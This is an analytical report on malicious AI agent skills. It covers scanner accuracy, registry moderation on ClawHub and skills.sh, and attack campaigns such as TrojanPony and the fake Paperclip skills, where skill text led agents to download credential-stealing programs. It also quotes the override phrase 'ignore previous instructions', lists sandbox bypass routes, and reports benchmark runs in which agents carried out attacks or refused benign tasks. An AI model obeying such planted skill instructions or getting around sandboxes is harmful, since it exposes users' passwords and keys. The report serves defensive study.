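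This is good evidence that most of the flagged skills belong to ordinary projects, but weaker evidence that the skills are safe. Holzbauer and colleagues counted a case as suspicious only when the skill matched the code around it and the repository as a whole looked suspicious, so a harmful skill in an otherwise legitimate repository could pass. The model also read at most 100 lines from each of three code files. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build a convincing repository around a harmful skill.

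Two researchers manually inspected only 18 repositories and judged all of them benign, a result still consistent with a malicious rate of up to 15%. The study also left out ClawHub, whose skills come without a repository to examine, so the 0.52% is weak evidence about the registry where attackers ran the ClawHavoc campaign.

The figure is consistent with Xiong and Zhang's 39%, because an honest project can easily contain a skill that collects more data than it discloses.

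### Tests on skills built to be malicious

A more direct way to measure a scanner's sensitivity is to test it on skills known to be harmful. For *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) assembled 91 malicious and 50 benign skills, mainly to study how agents behave when using them. They also tested several scanners on the files before running any agent.

Cisco's static rules flagged 26 of the 91 malicious skills. The other static scanner, MalBench, flagged 31. Adding a language model to MalBench raised its count to 44, and SkillScan, which also uses a language model, flagged 50. Each of these four flagged between 3 and 7 of the benign skills. VirusTotal flagged no skills, malicious or benign, when the researchers uploaded each one as a zip file.

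VirusTotal's score of zero partly reflects how Zhuang and colleagues built the test. Only 10 of their 91 malicious skills came from ClawHub, and they made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular benign skills. For safety, they directed the attacks at harmless addresses and fake services. VirusTotal relies heavily on recognising known malware and known bad addresses, and most of these skills contained neither. The test still shows that VirusTotal offers little protection against an attack nobody has seen before, particularly one in written instructions.

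Zhuang and colleagues' own language-model judge did much better, flagging 80 of the 91 malicious skills and only 2 of the 50 benign ones. They based its prompt on earlier attacks and their analysis of likely ones, and they used the same kinds of knowledge to build the test, so its advantage might shrink on skills that someone else collected.

Results for a single scanner vary greatly between tests. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) and *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) both evaluated Cisco's scanner and reached almost opposite results. The last column of the table divides the share of malicious skills flagged by the share of benign skills flagged. At a ratio of 1, the scanner would flag both kinds equally often, so a flag would not help tell them apart.

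| Test | Cisco setting | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | No language model | 2.5% | 1.1% | 2.3 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Static rules | 29% | 10% | 2.9 |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | No language model | 91% | 55% | 1.7 |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | With a small language model | 85% | 67% | 1.3 |

The tests used different skills and settings, either of which can change how easily the scanner raises a flag. In the test where the scanner caught 91% of the malicious skills, it also flagged more than half of the benign ones. In all four rows, a flag is only modest evidence that a skill is malicious.

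*The Devil Wears Markdown* found that adding a language model made Cisco's scanner slightly worse, but the model was small, with 8 billion parameters. The paper's own system also caught 68 of 80 malicious skills, with 5 false alarms to Cisco's 40, but it had the help of a model about 15 times larger and evidence from running the skills. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the system's design and how much from its stronger model.

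*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) shows that a scanner's accuracy can depend heavily on which language model it uses. On one difficult test set, a scanner that combines rules with a language model caught 92.6% of malicious skills with DeepSeek-V4 but only 38.9% with GPT-5.4. On the other six sets, changing the model changed its detection rate by at most four percentage points. Another scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, did worst on the difficult set with DeepSeek-V4, catching 9.5%. A model that works well in one scanner can evidently do badly in another, and an average over all the sets would hide this.

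The reference labels can also be wrong. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* reviewed the malicious skills that scanners had apparently missed and attributed 65 of the misses to labelling errors in the test sets.

Scanners are even less accurate when skills are deliberately disguised. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that disguised skills passed most of the scanners that researchers tested in mid-2026.

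### Why estimates of harmful skills differ so much

Published estimates of the share of bad skills range from more than a third to less than one in 600, mostly because the researchers counted different things. Huszcza, writing for Snyk, gives three rates for one set of skills, and *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), an earlier study by several of Liu's collaborators, gives two.

| What the researchers counted | Share of skills | Skills examined | Source |
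|---|---|---|---|
| Any security issue | 36.8% | 3,984 | Huszcza |
| A potentially dangerous pattern | 26.1% | 31,132 | *Agent Skills in the Wild* |
| At least one critical issue | 13.4% | 3,984 | Huszcza |
| Severe signs that suggest malicious intent | 5.2% | 31,132 | *Agent Skills in the Wild* |
| Malicious skills that Snyk confirmed | 1.9% | 3,984 | Huszcza |
| A malicious verdict from ClawHub | 0.3% | 67,453 | Koc and colleagues |
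| Malicious behaviour, confirmed by running the skill | 0.16% | 98,380 | Liu and colleagues |

Studies that require stronger evidence report smaller shares of problematic skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* attributes most of its 26.1% to negligence. Its scanner had a precision of 86.7% on a validation set of 200 skills, so mistaken matches do not explain most of the high rate. But a correctly matched pattern does not prove that a skill is an attack.

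*Scan Before You Install* (2026) scanned 2,197 skills, of which 1,587 remained after translated and adapted copies were removed. Three outside analysts checked the findings, and the researchers wrote a working attack for each of the 41 distinct vulnerabilities that survived. That is about one for every 39 skills, far below one in four, though the scanner may have missed others.

The share of skills found to be malicious also depends on where and when researchers looked. Snyk's rate of confirmed malicious skills is about twelve times the rate Liu and colleagues found. Snyk took its skills from ClawHub and skills.sh and published in February 2026, shortly after attackers had flooded ClawHub with malicious skills. Liu and colleagues collected theirs in January from two sites that index GitHub.

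Even the lowest estimate is uncertain. Liu and colleagues ran each suspicious skill for at most 60 seconds and describe their 157 confirmed cases as a lower bound. They later reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed and concluded that 93.2% contained triggers the test had not set off. If the same share of all 4,130 had such triggers, and all of those skills were malicious, the total would rise to about 4,000, or 4% of the collection. But nobody had seen these skills do harm, and a script that runs only under certain conditions may have an innocent purpose.

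The number of malicious skills is also a poor guide to the number of attackers. One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, using copies of one template to impersonate different brands. Without that publisher, the malicious share would fall from 0.16% to 0.07%. A registry's apparent malware rate can therefore double in a few weeks because of one attacker, and halve once that attacker's skills are removed.

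### Why most alarms are false when malicious skills are rare

Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills and 30 of them are malicious, about the proportion that ClawHub's verdicts suggest. Suppose also that a scanner has a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 81%, the rates of the LLM-based scanner in Xiong and Zhang's study. The example is only illustrative, because the reviewers in that study were looking for more than malice.

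The scanner would catch about 18 of the 30 malicious skills and miss 12. It would also flag 19% of the 9,970 acceptable skills, or about 1,900, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. At ten minutes each, checking the alarms would take one person eight 40-hour weeks.

The same scanner had a precision of 67% in Xiong and Zhang's pool, because about 39% of the skills there deserved a flag by the reviewers' standard. It is reasonable to use the scanner to find skills that need a closer look, but it is poor at deciding which skills are malware.

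A clean result is also less informative than users might expect. Before the scan, a skill picked at random had a 0.3% chance of being malicious. If the scanner didn't flag it, that chance would fall to 0.15%. The remaining risk is small, but a single malicious skill could steal every password on the machine.

Real tests give similar results. Liu and colleagues calculated that Cisco's scanner would have had a precision of at most 1.1% on their collection even if it had caught all 157 confirmed malicious skills. In *SkillGate* (2026), which introduces a competing detector, malicious files made up 9.1% of the test, about thirty times their share in the illustration. At the most favourable thresholds, the scanner ClawVet flagged 756 of the 1,500 benign files and SkillScanner flagged 261. The published scores still imply a precision of only roughly 15% for ClawVet and 21% for SkillScanner.

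Older package registries have had the same problem. Xiong and Zhang cite a 2023 study by Vu, Newman and Meyers of malware scanning on PyPI, the main Python package registry. PyPI's administrators wanted a false-alarm rate close to zero, but the scanners did not achieve it. That demand makes sense for a registry that blocks automatically, because each false alarm would stop a legitimate author's release.

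For half the alarms in the illustration to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag only 18 of the 9,970 acceptable skills, which requires a specificity of 99.8%. Static analysis, the most specific scanner in Xiong and Zhang's study, had a false-alarm rate about 25 times that limit. *MaliciousSkillBench* found that none of the detectors it tested combined high sensitivity with few false alarms. SkillSpector without its language model had a much lower false-alarm rate than static analysis had in Xiong and Zhang's study, 0.55%, but it caught no malicious skills. A simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but wrongly flagged 62.4% of the benign ones.

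### Combining several scanners

A registry with several scanners could act when any of them flags a skill, or only when all of them do. Acting on any flag catches at least as many bad skills as the best single scanner, but it also includes every scanner's false alarms. Waiting for all the scanners to agree removes most false alarms, but lets through any bad skill that even one scanner misses.

Xiong and Zhang's results are detailed enough to estimate both rules. The table applies the estimates to the illustrative registry of 10,000 skills.

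| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bad skills caught, of 30 | False alarms, of 9,970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-based scanner alone | 61% | 81% | About 18 | About 1,900 |
| Any of the three scanners flags | About 65% | About 69% | About 20 | About 3,100 |
| All three scanners flag | At most 21.7% | At least 95.4% | At most 7 | At most 460 |

Adding static analysis and VirusTotal to the LLM-based scanner would catch one or two more bad skills and produce about 1,200 more false alarms. Acting on a flag from any of the three scanners would catch an estimated 65% of bad skills, compared with about 77% if the scanners missed skills independently. The gap suggests that they tended to miss the same skills, although the sample is too small to be sure.

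Koc and colleagues interpret the low overlap as a sign that the scanners specialise in different risks and therefore complement one another. Xiong and Zhang reply that two scanners can also disagree because one or both are wrong, so low overlap doesn't prove that they complement each other. For the broad concerns that human reviewers raised, the evidence favours Xiong and Zhang, since the two extra scanners contributed little.

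The case for specialisation is stronger for malware, where VirusTotal flagged 150 of ClawHub's 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector only 14. Even for malware, acting on a flag from any of the three scanners is a poor rule, because it would catch 156 of the 206, only 6 more than VirusTotal alone, while raising the number of clean skills flagged from 1,847 to 15,273. Requiring all three to agree would catch at most 14. VirusTotal's results helped shape the verdicts behind these counts, so the counts probably overstate its accuracy.

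A rule of acting on any scanner's flag is even harsher when a registry applies it to whole repositories. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 19.3% of skills on skills.sh had a flag from at least one scanner, but 45.9% of repositories contained a flagged skill. Among repositories with more than 1,000 installations, the share was 61.4%. A repository with more skills is more likely to trigger a false alarm, so the rule penalises developers for publishing more.

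Koc and colleagues recommend keeping the scanners' findings separate instead of merging them into one allow-or-block decision. A registry could, for example, block a skill when VirusTotal detects malware in it, but warn the user when SkillSpector flags broad permissions. This would use each scanner for the risk it detects best, and a mistaken warning would do much less harm than a mistaken block.

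A registry could also use a cheap scanner to choose which skills to check more carefully. Holzbauer and colleagues spent about $24 examining the repositories of 3,000 flagged skills, so the second check need not be expensive. In the illustrative registry, if the second check cleared 99% of the false alarms and none of the malicious skills, 18 malicious skills and 19 acceptable ones would remain, few enough for a person to review in a day. The 12 malicious skills that the first scanner missed would not get a second check.

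## What registry moderation does, and where it fails

A scanner's warning protects only the people who see it and act on it, while a registry's operator can act for every future user by refusing a skill, hiding it or banning its publisher. The operator also knows things about publishers that aren't in a skill's files. Operators have much more power when the registry stores the files itself, as ClawHub does, than when it only links to them, as skills.sh does.

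### Powers that only a registry has

A hosting registry can reject an uploaded skill before any user sees it, without first deciding whether the skill is malicious. For example, it could refuse every skill that contains a compiled program. A user with a scanner could apply the same rule, but only on their own machine.

Requiring accounts lets a registry act against publishers as well as files. On ClawHub, a severe finding can put a publisher under a moderation hold, and their later uploads may then be hidden until someone reviews the case. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, severe abuse can also lead to a ban, revoked access tokens and removed listings. A ban can remove many skills at once, since one publisher may have published dozens, but an attacker can return with another GitHub account.

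Signed-in ClawHub users can report impersonation, undeclared permissions or suspicious installation steps, and brand owners can claim their names through a separate process. ClawHub does not take reports of vulnerabilities in a skill's own code but refers them to the publisher, and it does not patch other people's skills. Moderation therefore addresses deception more than carelessness, though carelessness probably accounts for most flawed skills.

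A registry's records can also support a verdict when the files look harmless. In the May snapshot, the 50 malicious verdicts (24.3%) without a scanner flag were based on such records. This is the clearest sign that a registry has useful evidence of its own, but the percentage may overstate the benefit. Some of the 50 may be skills whose scans failed, and others may be policy decisions, such as rejecting the skill that promotes ways around CAPTCHAs. People have confirmed that some skills in the snapshot are malicious, but Koc and colleagues have not released those labels, so outsiders cannot check how many of the 50 were harmful.

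### How ClawHub reviews a skill

ClawHub's automated review began in February 2026 with VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw's announcement, ClawHub packed each new skill into a zip file, computed a hash (a short fingerprint of the contents), and looked it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal had no analysis of the file, ClawHub uploaded it for a scan that included a summary of the skill's behaviour by Google's Gemini model. The zip file also contained the publisher's details, so a malicious skill re-uploaded from a new account would have a new hash and need a new analysis.

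ClawHub automatically approved skills that VirusTotal's model considered benign, put a warning on suspicious ones but left them available, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. OpenClaw acknowledged from the start that VirusTotal would miss some threats, especially harmful instructions written in ordinary language. It later added scanners better suited to detecting such instructions and had a separate language model make the final decision.

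| Date in 2026 | Scanners | Model behind the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| February | VirusTotal | Gemini, as part of VirusTotal's service |
| 13 March | VirusTotal | GPT-5-mini, in one published verdict |
| Late May | VirusTotal, static analysis, SkillSpector and, on 24 May, AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.5 for 99.6% of skills |
| July | VirusTotal, static analysis and SkillSpector | GPT-5.5 |

In March, GPT-5-mini rated an antivirus skill suspicious with medium confidence, partly because the skill sent content to a remote service (ClawHub, *ClawScan security*, 2026). OpenClaw's *Security Audits* listed Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, on 24 May, but the review no longer included it by July. Changes to the review matter to publishers because a skill's label can change even when its files do not. Koc and colleagues warn that a different model could move the boundary between clean and suspicious, the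 two labels that nearly all skills on ClawHub receive.

By late May, ClawHub was reviewing skills before they entered the catalogue. The reviewing model, part of a system called ClawScan, receives the skill's files and metadata, the scanners' findings and information about the publisher. According to the 9 July edition of OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the model mainly checks whether the skill's name, description, requested access and contents are consistent. Access to a password is acceptable if the skill needs that access and discloses it. The model rated its own confidence as high in 87.1% of its May verdicts, but nobody has published a comparison with human judgements.

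A detection doesn't automatically decide ClawHub's verdict on a skill. VirusTotal flagged the skill agent-tinman, which also contained "ignore previous instructions", a phrase typical of prompt injection. ClawHub labelled it suspicious rather than malicious, pending human review.

In May, OpenClaw's *API and trust* listed the possible outcomes as clean, suspicious and malicious, while the July guide uses Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious. Review means the user should read the findings first, and Warn signals a high-impact concern. A risk level, separate from these labels, shows how much power the skill has when used as intended. Keeping the two separate helps with skills like Granola, which needs extensive access for a legitimate purpose. ClawHub hides low-confidence findings from the public page, which makes the page easier to read but leaves out some evidence a careful user might want.

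When ClawHub blocks a version as malicious, its publisher can download the scan results, fix the skill and upload a new version. Honest publishers need these results to correct mistakes, but an attacker can also use them to adjust a skill until it passes. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Trail of Bits, a security firm, had got past ClawHub's detector by early June and concluded that attackers could succeed by repeatedly adjusting a skill.

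### Daily rescans, skill cards and signing

OpenClaw promised in February to rescan every active skill daily. Because ClawHub keeps a fixed copy of each release, a rescan mainly helps find malware that antivirus companies have learned to recognise since the first scan. It cannot detect a change on an outside website unless the scanner also visits that site. In the May snapshot, 1,580 skills had no VirusTotal result and 233 had an outdated one, together 2.7% of the total.

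The review also produces a skill card, modelled on the "model cards" that AI developers use to describe a model's origin and risks. The card can help a user decide whether to accept a skill's access, but it is only as reliable as the review.

The last planned step was to digitally sign skills, which would let an installer check that files from any source were exactly the ones ClawHub had reviewed. In May, Koc and colleagues described signing as proposed but not implemented. OpenClaw's July guide mentions neither signing nor skill cards, so it is unclear whether either has developed further.

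Since May, outsiders have become able to run much of the review themselves. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026; version 0.1.6 released 17 July) is an open-source program with a preset that OpenClaw says matches ClawHub's production system. The preset runs SkillSpector and static analysis, then uses GPT-5.5 to produce a verdict. It does not include VirusTotal, and outsiders would not normally have ClawHub's moderation records. They can therefore reproduce most of the file inspection, but probably not the verdicts that depend on a publisher's history.

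OpenClaw justifies this design by saying that its *ClawHub Security Signals* study found that combining scanners with a judge works better than using any single scanner. Koc and colleagues did not test that in the study. They measured how often the scanners agreed, and they say they did not measure whether the results were correct.

### What Vercel can do on skills.sh

Vercel has less control over skills.sh. Holzbauer and colleagues found that the site does not authenticate publishers. Installing a skill is enough to list it, so attackers can list their own skills by installing them. Vercel can remove the listing, but it has no publisher account to ban, and only GitHub or the repository's owner can delete the files.

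Vercel's rule is to remove skills that fail all three partners' audits. In early 2026, Gen's tool failed 13.8% of the skills it scanned, Snyk's 7.7% and Socket's 3.8%. The rule could therefore have removed at most about 4% of those skills, and probably far fewer because the scanners rarely agree. This protects developers from a single tool's false alarms, but a malicious skill can avoid removal under the rule by passing just one audit.

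A skill in the TrojanPony campaign passed all three. The attackers published supposedly improved copies of popular skills and bundled them with a renamed copy of the genuine updater for the text editor Notepad++. When the updater started, it loaded an altered library from the same folder, which installed a password-stealing program. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the updater still had a valid digital signature, which may have made the package look more trustworthy to scanners.

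AIR, the security company that discovered the campaign, published its findings on 26 November. The malicious skill was still on skills.sh three days later, according to Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026). A rule against listing skills with bundled programs would have kept this version out even if nobody had recognised the malware. It would also have excluded legitimate skills that include a program, and the attackers could have responded by having the skill download the program later.

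### Content that changes after approval

A review covers a skill as it was at the time, but on an indexing registry, the publisher can later change the files behind the same listing. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 campaign on skills.sh that worked this way.

The attacker imitated Paperclip, a popular AI tool. On 2 July they created a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai, resembling the real paperclipai, and copied the whole project, including its skills. Three days later, skills.sh recorded the first installations. The skill files were still unchanged copies of the legitimate ones, so they contained no malicious instructions for a scanner to find.

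On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide to the skills. It told agents to download and run a program as a normal part of installing Paperclip. The program searched more than 100 places for passwords and access keys and sent what it found to the attacker. The SKILL.md files still described ordinary tasks and contained no download command. They directed agents to the setup guide only when Paperclip needed installing or starting, so a reviewer who read only those files could easily have missed the attack.

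The skills reached eighth place on the site's trending list that same day. They stayed available until 2 August, 22 days after the change. The registry had not found the problem itself, but Vercel and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. The same attacker also put two infected packages on PyPI, the Python registry, where outsiders identified the first in under two hours and the second within one. Both packages still recorded downloads after that, until 26 July.

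The installation counters for the Paperclip skills added up to more than 1.7 million, but this is not the number of victims. Some installations happened before the skills became malicious, and the total includes separate counts for skills that users could install from the same repository. Several skills had nearly 300,000 installations each, which suggests that many installations were counted more than once. Zenity Labs does not know how many people lost data.

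ClawHub stores each release, which would have made this attack harder. The attacker would have had to submit the altered skill as a new version, giving the reviewer another chance to find the download command. Storing the files helps much less when the harmful instructions are on a website the skill links to.

AIR demonstrated this second route in June with a skill called brand-landingpage, advertised as a way to build web pages with Stitch, Google's design tool. For installation instructions, the skill sent agents to a website that AIR controlled, which at first led to the genuine Stitch documentation. The scanners AIR tried, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those on skills.sh, rated the skill safe. After people had installed it, AIR replaced the instructions with ones to download and run a script. The script was harmless and only sent AIR the user's email address.

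*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) found that the skill contained instructions for the agent to treat the documentation as "ground truth", install whatever was missing and avoid bothering the user with technical details. This looked like good engineering, and an honest author might write the same for a tool that changes often. The only false element was the address, which belonged to AIR, not Google.

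AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the figure to AIR, and nobody has confirmed it independently. AIR was about to launch a managed skill marketplace, so it had a commercial reason to make the danger look large. The method is easier to verify than the number of agents reached, because Hoppe could inspect the skill and its links directly.

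A registry could ban skills that tell agents to follow outside instructions, but it would lose many legitimate ones. It could instead recheck the linked pages at each rescan. That would catch a page that had simply been replaced, but an attacker could show the registry one page and agents another.

### Taking over an abandoned repository

An attacker can also take over an honest developer's skill listing. When a developer changes their GitHub username, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, so links in a skill registry continue to work. But someone else may be able to register the old username and create a repository with the old name. The registry's link would then lead to that person's files, and the listing would still show the popularity the original developer had earned.

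GitHub prevents this for repositories that were popular enough before the change by permanently retiring their names. Holzbauer and colleagues looked for skills that this protection did not cover. They registered the abandoned usernames and checked whether GitHub would accept the old repository names, but stopped before creating the repositories so that the redirects would still work. They kept the usernames so that attackers couldn't take them.

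Of the 121 vulnerable skills the researchers found, 77 were in five repositories on skills.sh, and 44 were in two repositories on a smaller site called SkillsDirectory. Most of the affected skills on skills.sh had few downloads, with a median of 25 and a maximum of 2,032. There may have been more vulnerable skills, because the researchers had to register each account by hand and tested only repositories with at least five stars. They demonstrated the weakness but did not report that any attacker had used it.

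Holzbauer and colleagues recommended that registries distribute their own copies of skills, as ClawHub does. A stored copy stays the same when a GitHub username changes hands, but it offers less protection against an attacker who steals a developer's login and publishes a new version under the developer's name. In the TrojanPony campaign, attackers used a stolen GitHub token to add malware to 20 repositories belonging to real developers.

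### Removed skills that remain installed

Removing a skill from a registry stops new installations from that listing, but it does not delete copies already on users' machines, and agents can continue to load them. After Vercel and Microsoft removed the fake Paperclip skills, users still had to delete their own copies, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. If the malware has already run, deleting the skill is not enough. Zenity Labs advises treating the machine as compromised and replacing any passwords and keys the malware could have read.

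Other copies of a malicious skill can also remain online after the original is gone. In February, ClawHub removed a malicious skill that posed as the registry's own command-line tool, but Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* found an active variant with nearly 100 installations. The original TrojanPony account had disappeared by late November, yet AIR counted 413 forks of its repositories (copies under other GitHub accounts). A registry can remove only its own links to these copies.

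The remaining option is to warn people who installed the skill. OpenClaw says it will publicly disclose a vulnerability in ClawHub's service if malicious content reaches users because of a platform failure, or if users need to change their passwords. It is less clear whether a malicious skill that passes review counts as a platform failure. A public notice also helps only those users who see it and remember what they installed.

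### Curated collections and their cost

A stricter approach is for a company to keep its own copies of approved skills and let employees install only those. Changes to the original repository then have no effect until someone at the company accepts them, and an abandoned GitHub account can't be used to redirect the company's installations. The Hacker News recommends a similar arrangement, with a single controlled source and a new check whenever a skill changes.

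Some vendors now scan skills at upload. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* describes a scanner, still in beta, that checks skills when an organisation uploads them and before developers receive them. Anthropic scans skills and plugins that users upload to Claude, and an organisation can choose which roles the scanning covers. Skills that pass install normally. If Claude cannot fully verify a skill, users must acknowledge a warning before using it. Skills found to be malicious are unavailable by default. Administrators can see the results in an inventory, which gives them a starting point if a skill later proves harmful.

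Approved skills still need careful review. AIR submitted its test skill to a GitHub collection of 156 skills, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. The collection had about 36,000 stars, and the skill benefited from that reputation. Hoppe found the file still there on 23 September, three months after AIR revealed the test. A private copy would not have solved the problem, because the skill linked to dangerous instructions on AIR's website. The reviewers would have had to reject the link or keep their own copy of the documentation.

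The main drawback of a curated collection is how much it leaves out. On 22 June, ClawHub listed more than 400 times as many skills as the collection AIR entered. At ten minutes per skill, one person working 40 hours a week would need more than five years to review the 68,096 skills that ClawHub listed in July, without checking any updates. The same person could review 200 skills in less than a week. A collection of that size may be enough for a company whose employees do similar work, but it is a poor fit for people who use agents for unusual tasks.

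A company's private collection of skills protects employees only if the company also blocks other sources, because employees who cannot find what they need may copy a skill directly from GitHub. Keeping private copies delays attacks, but it also delays repairs, since employees continue to use a vulnerable version until someone approves the original author's fix.

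## What sandboxes and permissions do, and where they fail

Once an agent starts following a harmful skill, the two controls left on the user's machine are the sandbox and a permission system that determines which actions need approval.

### The parts of a sandbox

File rules set separately which folders a program can read and which it can change. When a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, shell commands can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder, but they can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords. Anthropic documents this default and leaves users to name the files they want to hide. Some files inside the project also need protection from changes, because a command that could edit the agent's settings might give itself more access. Claude Code and Codex therefore make parts of their own configuration read-only.

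A network allowlist lists the addresses a program may contact. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands have no direct internet connection. Their traffic goes through a proxy, a relay program that checks each requested address against the list. By default the proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can check where data is going but not what the data is. Allowing a large site such as github.com is therefore risky, because data could be sent to an attacker's account there.

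Credential isolation keeps passwords and keys away from the commands that a skill runs. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the hosted version of Codex supplies secrets only while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts work. Claude Code can instead mask a key by giving the command a placeholder. The proxy swaps in the real key only on requests to addresses the user has chosen, so a script can use the key without being able to copy it. Users must list each key they want masked.

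Process limits cap the memory, processor time and number of programs an agent can use. An example in OpenClaw's *Configuration* allows one processor, 1 GB of memory and 256 processes. Those limits would stop a hidden cryptocurrency miner from taking over the machine, but they wouldn't stop a script that steals one password, because it needs almost no resources.

An approval prompt puts the decision to a person. If the user agrees, the action goes ahead, even if it leaves the sandbox.

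File and network limits depend on each other. A hijacked agent could send out any key it can read if the sandbox doesn't limit its network access. If the sandbox limits only the network, the agent could plant a command in a startup file, and the command would later run outside the sandbox with full network access.

### What a skill declares and what the host enforces

A skill's allowed-tools field works more like a request than a limit. It lists pre-approved tools, but leaving a tool off the list does not forbid it. The host, meaning the agent program and the operating system beneath it, enforces whatever limits exist.

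Few skills declare their capabilities in a structured form. Xiong and Zhang searched the readable ClawHub skills from June 2026 for 12 kinds of privileged capability, such as running commands or reading credentials. Their program looked first for a declared field, then for wording in the text that suggested the capability. Only 450 of its 153,986 matches (0.3%) came from declared fields. Many of the other matches may be harmless, but an installer that relied on declarations would have almost nothing to check.

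Host settings can also come from a stranger, because a downloaded project may contain its own Claude Code settings file. That file cannot turn off file isolation, but it can list commands to run outside the sandbox unless an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory. Those commands still go through the normal approval process.

### Defaults in Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw

The three agents start with very different protections. The table follows Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, OpenAI's from June and OpenClaw's from July.

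| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox by default | Off | On | Off |
| What the sandbox covers | Shell commands only | Commands the model generates | Tools, including file editing, but not the main Gateway program |
| Where the agent can write, with the sandbox on | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders | A separate workspace |
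| Network, with the sandbox on | No addresses until someone approves them | Off | Off |
| Ways to get around it | Excluded commands, or retrying a failed command outside the sandbox | A full-access setting, also called "yolo" | "Elevated" commands that run on the host |
| Scope of the limits | The session and its subagents | The whole agent | One container per agent, or per session if the user chooses |

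A malicious script in a newly installed Codex would therefore need the user's approval to contact an attacker's server, while in a newly installed OpenClaw it would run directly on the user's machine. Claude Code falls between them. Its sandbox is off, but since 14 August 2026 new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, in which a second model checks risky actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous (Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026)). Users who had already chosen another default keep it unless they agree to switch.

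Claude Code's sandbox also doesn't cover Claude's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages, which run under separate permission rules. A skill made only of text could therefore direct the agent to open a password file with the file-reading tool, even if the user has hidden that file from shell commands. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the whole agent runs inside the sandbox and can make outbound connections only to addresses that a rule allows.

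An agent can also keep running when its sandbox fails to start. By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing. On Windows, Claude Code has no sandbox unless the user runs it inside a Linux environment, whereas Codex has a native Windows sandbox.

None of the three products gives each skill its own limits. Codex has a separate approval setting for skill scripts, but that setting controls when the user sees a prompt. The scripts still share the agent's sandbox. If a user lets a calendar skill contact a mail server, every other skill in that agent can contact it too. OpenClaw users can get closer to separate limits by creating a second agent with stricter settings and running untrusted skills only there.

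### How agents behave with malicious skills

The sandbox has to stop more harmful steps when agents refuse fewer of them. For the main part of AgentTrap, Zhuang and colleagues ran agents with the same 91 malicious and 50 benign skills they had given to the scanners. In every task, the user made an ordinary request, such as editing a document or sending an email, and any attack came from the skill.

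Before each run, the researchers defined what would count as a successful attack, such as an extra recipient in the outgoing mail. They looked first for evidence in files, commands and simulated network traffic. Where the result depended on meaning, GPT-5.4-mini judged the record and had to cite the passages it relied on. A block counted only if the agent reached the attack and then refused it, warned about it or removed it.

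The model had a plain set of tools in some runs and ran inside Codex or Claude Code in others. The last column combines runs where the agent never reached the attack, runs that showed neither harm nor a block, and runs with too little evidence to judge.

| Model | Setup | Attack succeeded, of 91 | Blocked | No clear result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Plain tools | 43 (47%) | 0 | 48 |
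| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex | 64 (70%) | 2 (2%) | 25 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain tools | 55 (60%) | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex | 54 (59%) | 2 (2%) | 35 |
| Claude Haiku | Plain tools | 27 (30%) | 1 (1%) | 63 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 (79%) | 3 (3%) | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain tools | 17 (19%) | 30 (33%) | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 (36%) | 56 (62%) | 2 |
| Tencent HY3 Preview | Plain tools | 48 (53%) | 1 (1%) | 42 |
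| GLM 5.1 | Plain tools | 73 (80%) | 10 (11%) | 8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Plain tools | 58 (64%) | 1 (1%) | 32 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Plain tools | 75 (82%) | 5 (5%) | 11 |

Zhuang and colleagues also ran HY3 and GLM inside OpenClaw and recorded 37 and 44 successful attacks, respectively. These two results are best ignored because the models worked unreliably with OpenClaw and the outcomes for each model add up to 100 instead of 91.

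Only Sonnet blocked more attacks than it carried out. It blocked 30 with plain tools and 56 in Claude Code, which Zhuang and colleagues interpret as a sign that Claude Code can strengthen an agent's defences. But the number of successful attacks also rose, from 17 to 33. Among runs that ended in either harm or a block, Sonnet did harm in 36% with plain tools and 37% in Claude Code, while Haiku did harm in 96% with either. Claude Code seems mostly to have helped the models get far enough into a task to encounter the attack. This comparison is rough because many of the runs with plain tools had no clear result.

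Caution did not cost much usefulness. Sonnet with plain tools wrongly refused 5 of the 50 benign tasks, and no other combination refused any.

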